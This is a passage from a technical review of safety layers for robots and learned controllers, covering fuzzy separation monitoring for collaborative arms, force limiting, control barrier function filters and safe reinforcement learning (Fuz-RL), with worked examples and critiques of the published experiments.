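The permitted speed changes smoothly with distance but not necessarily with time. If a person 70 cm away turns round, it falls from 96% to 4% as fast as α can rise. Campomaggiore and colleagues chose a smooth curve to avoid sudden changes in acceleration, but the curve prevents them only while S stays roughly constant.

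### What a moving stop line gives up

Outside S, the fuzzy layer only slows the robot down. If S stayed at 0.62 m, the layer would still contain an ordinary hard interlock at that distance, with the same guarantee, whatever the shape of the curve. The slowdown outside S would make the robot's work take somewhat longer but would not reduce safety.

Changing α changes the interlock's threshold. At α = 0.2, S includes only 6 cm for movement. A person who turns back at 1.6 m/s covers 29 cm before the robot stops, and the robot moves another 2.5 cm. The missing 25 cm has to come from the allowances for reach and sensor error.

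With a perfect sensor, the person and robot would end up 6 cm apart. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 10.7 cm, the error Z_S is meant to cover, the person touches the arm while it is still moving. At an approach speed of 2.0 m/s, which ISO 13855 assumes at such short range, they touch even with a perfect sensor. The layer therefore no longer has a worst-case bound.

This worst case is unlikely for a person's whole body, because nobody walking away at full speed can reverse within 0.18 seconds. But a hand can dart back for a dropped screw while the rest of the body is turning away.

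The fuzzy rules are only part of the problem, because using a measured speed already weakens the bound. A person standing still has v_H = 0, so even at α = 1 the stop line is only 0.33 m away. If that person suddenly reaches out at 2.0 m/s, their hand travels 0.36 m before the robot stops.

A limit on acceleration would restore the bound without fuzzy rules. If people cannot accelerate at more than 5 m/s² in any direction, someone standing still could come at most 8 cm closer in 0.18 seconds, which gives S = 0.41 m. Someone walking away at 1.6 m/s could not come closer in that time, so S would be 0.33 m, less than the fuzzy version's 0.37 m. This saves space only if the limit is true. Hands accelerate much faster than bodies, so if the sensor cannot distinguish them, the controller would have to use the higher limit for hands.

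### The experiment with the Yaskawa arm

Campomaggiore and colleagues tested their system on a Yaskawa SIA5F arm in a 4 by 2 metre workspace. Two depth cameras, a Microsoft Kinect and an Intel RealSense, observed the scene from different sides. The software removed the background and the robot from the images and treated what remained as people. It represented the arm as a chain of spheres 10 cm in diameter, then found the closest pair of points between the arm and the person. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a simple model of motion, estimated the person's velocity.

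The arm mimicked applying sealant. After about 16 seconds, a person walked in and pretended to change a workpiece by hand, at varying distances from the arm. For almost the whole task, the person was closer than the S that the standard formula gives, but the arm kept moving at reduced speed. It stopped only when the person came within the smaller, fuzzy S.

The researchers conclude that the robot would have started and stopped frequently with the standard S. That is plausible, but they never ran the robot that way. They only plotted the standard S alongside the data from a single run of about 70 seconds. They gave no cycle time for either version and did not measure how hard the arm would hit someone. A later thesis by one of them, Lettera (2024), *A Multimodal Workspace Monitoring and Control System for Human-Robot Collaborative Workcells*, compares the fuzzy method with the standard one,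 but only on data from the same run.

Some of the constants are also doubtful. According to Campomaggiore's thesis, the reaction time of 0.10 seconds comes from how often the software published a new distance, about ten times a second. This may not include the time needed to capture and process the images. The thesis also explains that the researchers chose the reach allowance of 20 cm to make the zero-speed zone easy to see in the results. A braking distance of 0.563 mm over 0.08 seconds means an average speed of 7 mm/s, although they measured it with the arm fully extended and at top speed. Even from 0.25 m/s, steady braking over 0.08 seconds would take 1 cm.

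Campomaggiore and colleagues say that their method conforms to ISO/TS 15066. It keeps the structure of the formula and stops the robot at distance S. But the specification requires S to cover the person's movement until the robot has stopped, and a small α reserves only a fraction of the distance for that movement. The claim would need evidence that people cannot turn back quickly enough to cover the rest, and the experiment did not provide it.

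Their comparison also makes the standard look stricter than it has to be. The formula uses the person's speed *towards* the robot. If a person walking away counts as having zero speed in that direction, S drops to 0.33 m without fuzzy rules. This simpler rule is just as weak when the person turns back, but it is easier to check.

### An independent comparison

*Time to Contact for Robot Safety Stop in Close Collaborative Tasks* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and Alenyà, 2023) compared the fuzzy stop line with two crisp ones. The robot moved at 0.2 m/s until it stopped, without the gradual slowdown, so the test isolates the effect of moving the stop line.

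The standard method stopped the robot when the distance fell to (v_H + v_R) × 0.5 s, and the fuzzy method multiplied this distance by α. The third method, the paper's own proposal, stopped the robot when the time to contact, the equivalent of a car's time to collision, fell to 0.5 s. Time to contact depends on the actual closing speed, so it accounts for direction automatically.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues modeled the gripper and a person's hand as two spheres and simulated each situation 1,000 times with different hand speeds. The figures below are calculated from the average percentages they report, with the standard method set to 100. They give no average running time for the fuzzy method in the head-on case, but the difference in running time between it and the time-to-contact method was not statistically significant.

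| Situation | Running time, fuzzy | Running time, time to contact | Distance at stop, fuzzy | Distance at stop, time to contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving towards each other | – | 106 | 90 | 92 |
| Robot catching up with the hand | 123 | 211 | 89 | 51 |
| Hand catching up with the robot | 197 | 903 | 95 | 48 |

The fuzzy method let the robot run longer than the standard method when one party was following the other, but the crisp time-to-contact rule let it run much longer still. This is probably because the fuzzy controller uses only a graded indication of whether the distance is shrinking or growing, whereas time to contact uses the closing speed itself.

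The head-on case is the most worrying for the fuzzy method. It is the most dangerous situation, so α should be 1, yet the robot stopped about 10% closer to the person than under the standard formula. The centroid probably keeps α below 1, just as it kept the cart's fuzzy brake from engaging fully. In the earlier example, an α of 0.9 would take 3 cm off the 0.62 m.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues found no collisions, but each simulation ended as soon as the stop was triggered, so they could not test what happens when a hand speeds up while the robot is still braking. They also left out situations in which the person and robot move apart, where the fuzzy rules shorten the distance most.

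They then repeated the test with a real Kinova arm and a simulated person. When one was following the other, the fuzzy method let the arm get about 3 or 4% closer to its target than the standard formula did. For the time-to-contact method, the figures were 23% and 32%.

### Later versions of the Italian system

In *A Multimodal Approach to Human Safety in Collaborative Robotic Workcells* (2022), Costanzo, De Maria and Natale added a thermal camera and used machine learning to combine its images with those of the depth sensors. In the fuzzy rules described in Lettera's thesis, α is high if the point closest to the robot is as warm as a person and small if it is cooler.

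In one test, a person stood near the arm and took notes. The closest point to the arm was the notepad, at about 28 °C, instead of skin, at about 35 °C. The new rules lowered α, which let the arm move faster. This saves time, but a robot that hits a notepad pushes it into the hand behind it, and a thick glove might also be mistaken for an object. If a person walks towards the robot holding the notepad in front of them, one rule gives a high α and another a low one, and the centroid is in between.

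The group also tried the system in an aircraft factory cell that assembles fuselage panels. Lettera states that the software and the vision system did not meet the robot safety standard's minimum performance requirements. The test was therefore a dry run, with waiting periods in place of drilling and riveting.

Lettera also reports time savings for the cell in simulation. Assembling a panel by hand takes about 15 hours. The automated cell would cut this by 40%, to 9 hours, and letting a person work inside it at the same time would raise the saving to 48%, bringing the time to just under 8 hours. The extra hour or so comes from sharing the cell, which a crisp system could also allow, so it does not show that fuzzy rules save more time than crisp ones.

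The system that Lettera and colleagues built in 2025 no longer uses fuzzy rules. It gives the speeds in the formula a sign, so that S shrinks when a person walks away from the robot and grows when they walk towards it. The speed factor rises linearly from 0 at S to 1 at 2S. A fixed rule also stops the robot whenever a hand is within 0.30 m.

That fixed rule is essential. With the constants from 2019, a person leaving at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 0.25 m/s would give S = 4.5 cm. The whole ramp would lie between 4.5 and 9 cm, inside the fixed limit. The arm would run at full speed at 31 cm and stop at 30 cm, so the graded system would act like a crisp one. If the person turned back at 31 cm, the person and the arm would together cover 31 cm before the arm stopped, leaving no margin for errors.

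Lettera and colleagues tested the system on a UR5e arm that repeated a programmed pick-and-place movement. Twelve cameras tracked reflective markers on the workers' gloves with an accuracy of 0.2 mm. In a 40-second inspection task, the robot stopped twice, once while a technician was walking up at almost 1.8 m/s and again at 21 seconds, when the technician's hand came within 0.30 m. In a 60-second task with two workers, it stopped four times.

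All these stops had a clear cause, and the robot resumed gradually when the workers slowed down or left. But the researchers claim significant productivity gains without reporting a cycle time or running the same task with fixed zones. Their system tracks only the gloves and the tip of the arm, so it would not detect a head near the robot's elbow or a visitor without gloves. The 2019 system covered the whole body and the whole arm.

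*Application of Fuzzy Logic for Collaborative Robot Control* (2025), a review, lists robustness to uncertainty and greater safety among the advantages of fuzzy control. The arm studies do not support this for the stop line, where the fixed allowances C, Z_S and Z_R protect against uncertain measurements. The fuzzy rules leave these allowances unchanged, and a small α uses them up.

### Limiting the force of contact

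Power and force limiting does not depend on predicting where a person will go. The specification treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness k_b. Compressing this spring to the highest permitted force F takes an energy of F²/2k_b. The moving masses bring a kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ is the effective mass of robot and person combined: 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. Setting the two energies equal gives the contact speed limit that Manzardo and Vidoni (2025), in *On the improvement of the combination of Power and Force Limiting*, use:

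v_max = (F/√k_b) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

For example, with a permitted force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, a mass of 40 kg for the person and an effective mass of 5 kg for the arm, the speed limit is 0.42 m/s. If the arm's effective mass is 20 kg, the limit falls to 0.24 m/s. The limit applies however suddenly the person moves, as long as v is the relative speed of the arm and the person. It gives little protection against a sharp tool such as a drill bit, which can injure someone with far less force.

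The two methods can also be combined. The robot may then move fast at a distance if it can slow to the contact limit, not necessarily to a standstill, before anyone can reach it. At each step, Manzardo and Vidoni's method calculates the shortest time in which the arm can brake to this speed along its path. It then calculates the space the arm would sweep through while braking and the space the person might occupy in that time. If the two spaces overlap, the robot stops.

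An earlier method by other researchers always allowed for the longest time the robot might need to stop completely. Manzardo and Vidoni compared the two methods in simulation, with a UR5e arm performing five pick-and-place cycles while a moving point represented the person. An undisturbed cycle took 10 seconds at the fast setting and 20 at the slow one.

| Robot | Person's movement | Average cycle, full stopping time | Average cycle, braking to contact limit | Stops, full stopping time | Stops, braking to contact limit |
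|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 12.2 s | 10.0 s | 6 | 0 |
| Fast | Slow | 11.8 s | 10.8 s | 5 | 4 |
| Slow | Fast | 23.8 s | 23.4 s | 15 | 9 |
| Slow | Slow | 24.4 s | 24.2 s | 11 | 10 |

The new method reduced the total number of stops from 37 to 23 and shortened every cycle time, sometimes only slightly. The point representing a person followed a fixed course and did not react to the robot, so the figures might be quite different with a real person. Still, this is a controlled comparison of cycle times and stops, which the fuzzy studies lack. The improvement came from calculating the braking time more precisely, while the decision remained crisp.

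A contact limit could also make a moving stop line less dangerous. If the fuzzy system kept the arm below the limit whenever a person was within the standard S, a wrong α could cause a bump but not a serious injury, provided the tool was blunt. At 0.25 m/s, the arm in the earlier example would be within the illustrative limit for the lighter arm but slightly over the one for the heavier arm. Since the limit applies to relative speed, the layer would also have to allow for the person's movement, which may be faster than the robot's.

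### When a learned controller chooses the motion

The physical robots in these studies all followed programmed movements, and the safety layers rely on this in several ways. A learned controller can choose a different movement each time, so an engineer could not simply connect it to one of these layers.

The speed factor k is the most obvious problem, because it scales the commanded speed instead of capping it. Scaling is harmless on a programmed path, where the engineer knows the planned speed. But at k = 0.28, a learned controller that commands 1 m/s would still move the arm at 0.28 m/s, faster than its full programmed speed of 0.25 m/s. The layer should therefore calculate a limit of k × 0.25 m/s and reduce any faster command to that limit.

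Slowing a programmed path changes only its timing. A learned controller, however, chooses each command from camera images, and an arm that moves more slowly than it did in training produces unfamiliar images. The controller might then command larger movements to catch up. The speed cap would still hold, but the robot could fail at its task or behave erratically, so engineers would have to train the controller, or at least test it, with the cap on.

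The formula for S also needs more cautious values. A learned controller can reverse the arm between two checks, so an arm that is moving away from the person may move toward them next. The term v_R T_R should therefore use the highest speed that the layer permits, not the current speed. For an arm limited to 1 m/s, this increases the term from 2.5 cm to 10 cm.

Manzardo and Vidoni's method has a similar difficulty, because it calculates the braking movement along a path known in advance. Some learned controllers output a short sequence of movements at a time. The layer could check such a sequence and hold the arm to it, much as Black-Box Simplex does with its stored plan, but it would also need a braking movement for when the sequence runs out.

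The stopping time and braking distance depend on the arm's speed, load and reach. For a fixed task, an engineer can measure them with the parts the robot will carry. A learned controller might pick up something heavier and swing it at full stretch, so the layer has to either assume the heaviest load and the longest reach all the time or measure the load after every grasp. Assuming the worst case lengthens S and brings back some of the needless stops, while measuring the load makes safety depend on one more sensor.

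## Safety filters that intervene gradually but keep a fixed boundary

The fuzzy rules for the robot arm lost their worst-case bound because they moved the stop line. A control barrier function keeps that line fixed and varies only how fast the machine may approach it. Engineers call a safety layer built this way a safety filter, because it passes most commands unchanged and alters the rest as little as possible.

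### The barrier condition

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. (It is unrelated to the arm's fuzzy factor α.) Well inside the safe set, h may drop quickly. On the edge it may not drop at all, so a machine that starts inside the set stays there.

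As Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the main controller asked for. In its simplest form, it solves this problem at every moment:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here u_des is the learned controller's command and u is the command the motors receive. If u_des already meets the condition, u equals u_des.

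The simplest choice of α is multiplication by a constant γ. If h is the cart's distance d to the line, then ḣ is −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ γd.

The linear barrier condition is the same rule as the cart's graded linear cap, with γ = V/w, or 2 per second for the 1 m ramp, so a graded limit can keep forward invariance. The proof doesn't depend on how the designer computed the limit, so a fuzzy speed limit that never exceeds γd also keeps forward invariance if the brakes can follow it. The two-rule limit from the first section exceeds γd near the boundary, because it still allows at least 0.2 m/s at zero distance.

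The same rule appears in *Quadratic programming-based autonomous cruise control of an intelligent tugboat*, where h is the distance to an obstacle minus a minimum distance. A tug's engines produce a force and not a speed, so its designers apply the condition a second time, to the gap between the actual speed and the cap. For the cart, with a second constant k, this limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ k(γd − v) − γv.

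With γ = 2 and k = 5, a cart moving at 2 m/s starts to brake 1.4 m from the line, and the braking builds up from zero. With the plain ramp, the cart starts to brake at 1.0 m and its deceleration jumps to 4 m/s².

### What the guarantee requires

The brakes must be able to produce the deceleration the condition requires, which is γv on the straight cap. This is why the cart's ramp had to be at least 1 m long, which limits γ to 2 per second.

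The filter must also check often enough. If it sets the speed directly and holds it for a time Δt, the cart covers at most γdΔt before the next check. The cart stays behind the line if γΔt is at most 1, so γ = 2 allows up to half a second between checks. Sensor or brake delays require extra margin.

Finally, the model that predicts ḣ must be accurate. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that wrong parameters invalidate the guarantee, and that designing for the worst case restores it but reduces performance. Its algorithm updates the parameter estimates while the machine runs. The proof of forward invariance holds even if the estimates never reach the true values, but it covers only unknown parameters that enter the equations linearly. The tests were simulations of cruise control, a ground robot and a drone.

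The limit on γ disappears if h already includes the braking distance, as in the barrier h = d − v²/8 from the section on switching. Full braking keeps this h constant, so the brakes can always meet the condition, and γ affects only how early the filter intervenes. The table shows a cart that arrives at its top speed of 2 m/s, with a learned controller that never slows down. The last column assumes that the sensor overestimates distance by 10 cm.

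| γ (per second) | Braking starts at a reading of | Hardest braking | Speed at line, 10 cm bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 m | 2.0 m/s² | 0.24 m/s |
| 4 | 1.0 m | 3.0 m/s² | 0.67 m/s |
| 10 | 0.7 m | 3.9 m/s² | 0.88 m/s |
| No limit (crisp stop) | 0.5 m | 4.0 m/s² | 0.89 m/s |

All four designs have the same boundary, and with an accurate sensor none crosses the line. A low γ leaves more room for errors the model leaves out. If worn brakes could decelerate the cart at only 3 m/s², it would still follow its planned approach with γ = 2 but not with γ = 10. Compared with the straight ramp, which also starts at 1.0 m, γ = 4 brakes more gently but tolerates sensor bias less well, since the ramp reached the line at only 0.20 m/s.

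The correction for a cart, v²/8, is easy to calculate. For a drone among moving obstacles, it depends on speed, orientation and the obstacles' motion, and takes too long to compute for each new scene. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate the correction and subtracts it from the measured distance. Because the correction can never be negative, even a network with large errors cannot mark the inside of a detected obstacle as safe, though it could still underestimate the distance a fast robot needs to stop. In simulations and in experiments with ground and flying robots, the learned barriers avoided collisions better than hand-designed ones.

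### One parameter from late to early

In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn an existing safe set, which the machine can always remain inside, into a filter with a single adjustable parameter. Engineers can compute the safe set with standard tools. The method applies to machines described by linear equations with convex limits, meaning that the safe set has no dents.

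To find h, the filter shrinks or stretches this set around its centre until its edge just touches the current state. If the set has to shrink to 70% of its size, h is 0.3. At the centre h is 1, and on the original edge it is 0. At each time step, the filter then requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − s) × h(now),

where s lies between 0 and 1. With s = 1, the machine may use up its whole margin in one step, so the filter acts only when the next step would cross the edge. With s = 0.2, it may lose at most a fifth of the margin per step, and after three steps at least half remains.

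The setting s = 1 resembles what Hsu and colleagues call a perfect safety filter, which overrides a command only if the machine would otherwise immediately leave the largest possible safe set. By that standard, every smaller s interferes too much. Wabersich and colleagues recommend smaller values for machines with slow actuators or noisy sensors.

They tested the method on three systems:

- **Five linked inverted pendulums, simulated.** Computing a safe set for the ten state variables took about a second, whereas a classical method had not finished after 24 hours. The main controller sent random commands, and the pendulums started outside the safe set. The filter brought them back in and kept them there, taking 3.4 milliseconds per step on average.
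- **A car's steering at 30 km/h, simulated.** The main controller held a constant, unsafe steering command, and the car had to stay within 30 cm of its path. The filter kept it there, and s = 0.05 gave an earlier and smoother correction than s = 0.1.
- **A real electric motor.** The controller had to act every 150 microseconds. The researchers solved the optimisation problem beforehand and stored the answer as 127 simple formulas, so the slowest possible evaluation took 28 microseconds. Lowering s from 1 to 0.2 again made the intervention earlier and smoother.

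Because s applies at each step, its effect per second depends on how often the machine updates. For the car, which updates every 50 milliseconds, s = 0.05 corresponds to a γ of about 1 per second. For the motor, s = 0.2 corresponds to a γ of about 1,500 per second.

Recovery from outside the safe set requires a larger set in which the machine can withstand disturbances. The filter must then treat a shrunken version of that larger set as the safe one, which makes it stricter in normal operation. Wabersich and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the exact calculation of h in the car. This weakens the guarantee, because the machine then converges only to a neighbourhood of the safe set, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the network's largest error. None of the three tests used the filter with a learned controller.

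### When no command is good enough

Sometimes no available command meets the safety condition. An obstacle may appear within the stopping distance, or two constraints may require opposite movements. Parwana and Panagou (2023) add in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* that a filter that has a valid command now can have none later, especially with several constraints and limited motor output.

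A common remedy is a slack variable δ, which lets the filter break the condition at a price:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² + Mδ² subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h) − δ.

The large number M heavily penalises violations. The optimisation problem now has a solution whenever the motors can carry out at least one command, but it no longer guarantees safety. On the edge of the safe set, the slack relaxes the condition from ḣ ≥ 0 to ḣ ≥ −δ, which allows the machine to cross.

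The cart can cross even when it could have stopped. Suppose the filter sets its speed directly. Whenever the learned controller asks for more than γd, the solution is

v = (v_des + M × γd) / (1 + M).

This is a blended command in which the learned controller has a weight of 1/(1 + M). With M = 100 and a requested speed of 2 m/s, the cart is still moving at 2 cm/s when it reaches the line, and it stops 1 cm past it. If a broken controller outputs 200 m/s, the cart crosses the line at almost 2 m/s and stops a metre past it. Limiting the requested speed to 2 m/s before it enters the filter prevents this larger overshoot. A penalty proportional to δ instead of δ² would remove the remaining creep if M is large enough for the highest possible requested speed.

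A penalty only ranks the available commands, so it cannot help when none of them meets the condition. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s and an obstacle appears 30 cm ahead, it will still hit the obstacle at 1.26 m/s under full braking. Raising M brings the filter's command closer to full braking but cannot prevent the collision.

Slack can be harmless when it relaxes a requirement other than safety. Parwana and Panagou's filter has a slack variable on the requirement to make progress towards the goal, so the robot may fall behind schedule while the safety condition stays strict. *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead tries to avoid infeasibility by adding variables that adjust the safety constraint as the machine moves, so that a valid command exists more often and the safety guarantee remains.

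### Stuck at the edge

A filter can keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. If a pillar stands directly between the robot and its destination, the learned controller may keep commanding it to go straight ahead while the filter keeps reducing its speed. The filter stops the cart in front of the pillar, whereas the averaged steering command drove the cart into it.

Mestres and colleagues prove that such unwanted resting points lie only on the boundary of the safe set. For a simple robot, they are the points where the main controller drives it straight toward the obstacle. Their positions do not depend on the choice of h or α, so retuning γ changes how the robot approaches them but does not remove them.

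In systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, the number of these resting points is always odd, so there is at least one. Often it is a saddle point, and the slightest sideways deviation frees the robot. But some resting points are stable and draw the robot in from every nearby direction. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex obstacle in which this happens for every main controller that would otherwise reach the goal. To escape, the robot needs a planner that can send it around the obstacle by temporarily giving it a different target.

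Filters can also make the machine circle forever in a limit cycle or move away without bound. These faults have better remedies. In systems with two state variables, suitable filter settings rule out limit cycles, and under mild assumptions the right settings also keep the movement bounded. The results assume that the main controller always reaches the goal without a filter, which cannot normally be proved for a neural network. Kushwaha and Biron (2025, revised 2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list getting stuck and running out of valid commands as open problems for barrier filters around learned controllers.

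A filter can also fail because h leaves out part of the machine's state. On a cart that balances a pole, a filter that considers only the cart's position may stop the cart before it hits a wall but let the pole fall over. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show that a filter can keep h positive while other parts of the state grow without limit, even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter. They derive conditions that prevent this, which can include a large enough γ, so a cautious, low γ is not always safer. They advise checking these conditions for the chosen h and stabilising the rest of the machine at the same time.

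### A layer around a generalist robot policy

*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) puts a safety layer around a learned controller trained for many tasks and tests it on robot air hockey. Their longer 2025 paper, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, adds experiments in which a real arm picks up objects.

The layer uses a method called ATACOM, which serves the same purpose as a barrier filter but does not search for the nearest permitted command. Instead, it converts every command into a safe one:

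a_safe = a_drift + a_err + B × a_policy.

The matrix B depends on the arm's current position and reshapes the policy's command so that the movement satisfies the constraints. The term a_drift compensates for changes that would occur without a command. The term a_err is zero until something pushes the arm past a constraint, and then it brings the arm back.

The method needs a model of how the arm moves and a known, smooth formula for each constraint. The researchers covered the arm with imaginary spheres and put a box around each obstacle. Cameras and image-segmentation software located the obstacles, but the researchers drew the boxes themselves during the tests. The policy issued commands 15 times a second, and the layer recalculated its terms 60 times a second, so it could react between commands.

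The arm used π0, a vision-language-action model, fine-tuned on about 300 demonstrations by a human operator. Its task was to put objects into a box in three settings. The table gives the average time of the successful attempts.

| Task | Main hazard | Without layer | With layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a fruit | the table | 26 s | 24 s |
| Pick up a ball | a carton about 10 cm away | 23 s | 30 s |
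| Pick up an object | up to three obstacles | 22 s | 22 s |

The arm never violated a constraint with the layer. Without it, the arm often hit the table in the first task and knocked over obstacles in the other two, even when it completed the job. The average success rate was about the same with and without the layer. With it, the rate rose in the fruit task, because the arm gripped better when it did not hit the table, and fell in the task with the most obstacles.

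A different policy, Octo, controlled a simulated Kuka arm playing air hockey. The arm had to hit the puck into the goal without pressing into the table or exceeding its joint limits. Octo had learned from 500 safe demonstrations but still broke the constraints badly over 500 test episodes. With the layer, it did not break them and scored about as often. The layer also worked on the real arm, although Octo played worse there than in simulation.

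These results ease the worry that a layer which changes a robot arm's movement would confuse a learned policy that had never experienced it. Neither policy had trained with the layer, and both still did their jobs. The test was fairly mild, however, because the obstacles in the picking tasks stood still, and avoiding a person who reaches across the table would require a constraint that moves. Tölle and colleagues name the need to know every constraint in advance as the main limitation.

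### Letting fuzzy rules set γ

A fixed γ is a compromise, because a robot may need a low value near people and a higher one in a narrow corridor, where early braking would keep it from getting through. Fuzzy rules could choose γ from context. This would be much safer than using them to move a stop line, because the cap γd is zero at the line for every γ.

Parwana and Panagou state that the proof holds for a changing γ when γ stays within fixed bounds and changes smoothly, and a permitted command exists at every moment. Without the upper bound, γ could grow without limit as d shrank, which would allow full speed right up to the line.

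γ must fall slowly enough that some command is always permitted. On the straight cap with γ = 2, a cart 0.8 m from the line moves at 1.6 m/s. If γ suddenly drops to 1, the cap drops to 0.8 m/s, and no brakes can slow the cart instantly. Staying on the old cap already takes 3.2 of the cart's 4 m/s² of braking, so γ can fall by only about 0.1 over the next tenth of a second. The barrier that includes the braking distance avoids this problem too. Full braking satisfies its condition for every γ, so on the cart γ can even jump.

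A designer can also let the rules propose any value and correct it afterwards. Parwana and Panagou's method does not use fuzzy rules, but it accepts any update rule for γ, even a rule of thumb, and raises the result if the constraint would otherwise become impossible to meet. In their simulations of robots that share a space with uncooperative neighbours, γ depends on a "trust factor", which measures how easily a robot can satisfy the constraint given a neighbour's current movements. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2023) varies a similar parameter in cruise control on changing roads, also without fuzzy rules.

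No published work seems to use fuzzy rules to set γ itself. The closest work is *Local Path Planning for Mobile Robots Based on Fuzzy Dynamic Window Algorithm*, in which a fuzzy controller adjusts the weights that a motion planner uses to score possible movements. Those weights affect which movement the planner chooses but set no limit, so they provide no comparable guarantee.

Other researchers train networks to choose the parameter. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) warns that such networks can adjust the parameter overconfidently in conditions they were not trained for, and that existing methods can do little to detect this. By contrast, an engineer can test a fixed fuzzy rule base with two or three inputs over its whole range.

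Fuzzy rules for γ could not recover all the space that a moving threshold saves. On a wet floor that halves the cart's braking to 2 m/s², the barrier has to be d − v²/4, and the cart needs 1 m to stop from full speed. Switching back to d − v²/8 on a dry floor would make the threshold move again, and safety would then depend on the wetness sensor. If the sensor affects only γ, a wrong reading reduces comfort and tolerance for other errors. But the barrier then has to stay at d − v²/4 at all times, so even on a dry floor the cart starts braking from full speed at least 1 m before the line.

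## Graded risk inside the learned controller

The safety layers described so far change a command after the learned controller has issued it. Designers can also grade risk earlier, either in the signals that train the controller or in a second network that scores how dangerous each command is. Neither approach needs an accurate model of the machine or hand-written rules, but both give weaker guarantees.

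### A safety budget that holds on average

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the usual safe version, a constrained Markov decision process, the designer also assigns a cost to unwanted events and sets a budget B:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ B.

E is the average over many runs. Suppose each time step beyond a limit counts as 1 and the budget is an average of 1 per run. A controller that stays within the limit in 99 runs and spends 100 time steps beyond it in the hundredth meets this budget exactly.

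A controller that meets its constraints on average in training can therefore still violate them in a single run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method, whose safety theorem holds with high probability but bounds only the average cost. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, warn that limits on average cost can permit rare catastrophic failures.

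A stricter budget can target the worst runs. *SteinGate* (2026) applies a function to each run's total cost before averaging, so that high-cost runs can count for more. Another common constraint limits the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. In the example this average is 20, so the controller fails. But if the bad run happened only once in 10,000 runs, the average would be 0.2 and the controller would pass.

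### Fuzzy measures and the Choquet integral

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses fuzzy mathematics to train controllers that cope better with noisy sensors, disturbed motors and changes in the machine. It uses a fuzzy measure rather than if-then rules or membership functions. A fuzzy measure assigns a weight to every set of possibilities, from 0 for the empty set to 1 for the full set. Adding possibilities to a set never lowers its weight, but the weights of separate possibilities need not add up to the weight of their combination, as probabilities must.

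Suppose a disturbance is either small or large, and "small" has weight 0.5, "large" has weight 0.3, and the two together have weight 1. The remaining 0.2 could belong to either, so the probability of a small disturbance can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. The set of all probability distributions that give each outcome at least its weight is called the core.

The Choquet integral averages values using such weights. Let the controller expect a future reward of 10 after a small disturbance and 4 after a large one. It gets at least 4 in either case, and 6 more only if the disturbance is small:

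4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 7.

This is the lowest average that any probability in the core can give. The highest is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. When the combined weight exceeds the sum of the separate weights, as it does here, the Choquet integral gives a cautious estimate. For costs, Fuz-RL uses a mirrored version that returns the highest average in the core.

### How Fuz-RL uses them

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward that the controller can expect from there on. They use the Bellman operator, which updates this estimate from the immediate reward and the average value of the next state. Fuz-RL replaces that average with a Choquet integral over disturbance levels:

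new V(s) = average over commands of [reward + β × Choquet integral of V(next state)].

The discount factor β, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Wan and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the largest error by at most β, so repeated updates converge to a single answer.

Under their equivalence theorem, training with these integrals solves the same problem as planning for the worst disturbance model in a given set. Training this way would avoid a computationally demanding search for that model at every step. The budget would still limit the average cost under the worst model, not the cost of a single run.

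The theorem assumes that the fuzzy measure is cautious in the sense above, that its core lies within the given set of disturbance models, and that the core contains the worst model for reward and the worst for cost. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. In the example, the expected reward would be 4 if the disturbance were always large, but every model in the core has a small disturbance at least half the time. The proof's justification for including the worst cases in the core is that every disturbance level has a weight above 0. However, a positive weight on "small" excludes the case in which the disturbance is always large.

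The practical version also departs from the theory. A small neural network computes the weights for each state. According to the main text, a softmax function then makes them add up to 1, which reduces the fuzzy measure to an ordinary probability and the Choquet integral to a weighted average, with no added caution. The appendix mentions a sigmoid function instead, which would allow other sums, including sums above 1 that make the measure optimistic. The printed formula for rewards also applies the weights in the wrong order, so in the example it would give 8.2, the most favourable average, instead of 7.

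### What the Fuz-RL experiments found

Wan and colleagues added their method to three safe-learning algorithms, PPOL, CUP and CPPO, and also compared it with RAMU, which is designed for uncertain conditions. In the main tests, a simulated cart-pole and quadrotor had to hold a position or follow a path, with ten episodes for each of ten random seeds. The table gives the average reward and the share of constraint violations when a force disturbed the motors.

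| Task | PPOL | PPOL with Fuz-RL | RAMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, hold | 99 / 27% | 102 / 24% | 86 / 28% |
| Cart-pole, follow | 95 / 18% | 120 / 18% | 70 / 18% |
| Quadrotor, hold | 58 / 52% | 67 / 43% | 28 / 59% |
| Quadrotor, follow | 104 / 81% | 99 / 64% | 61 / 53% |

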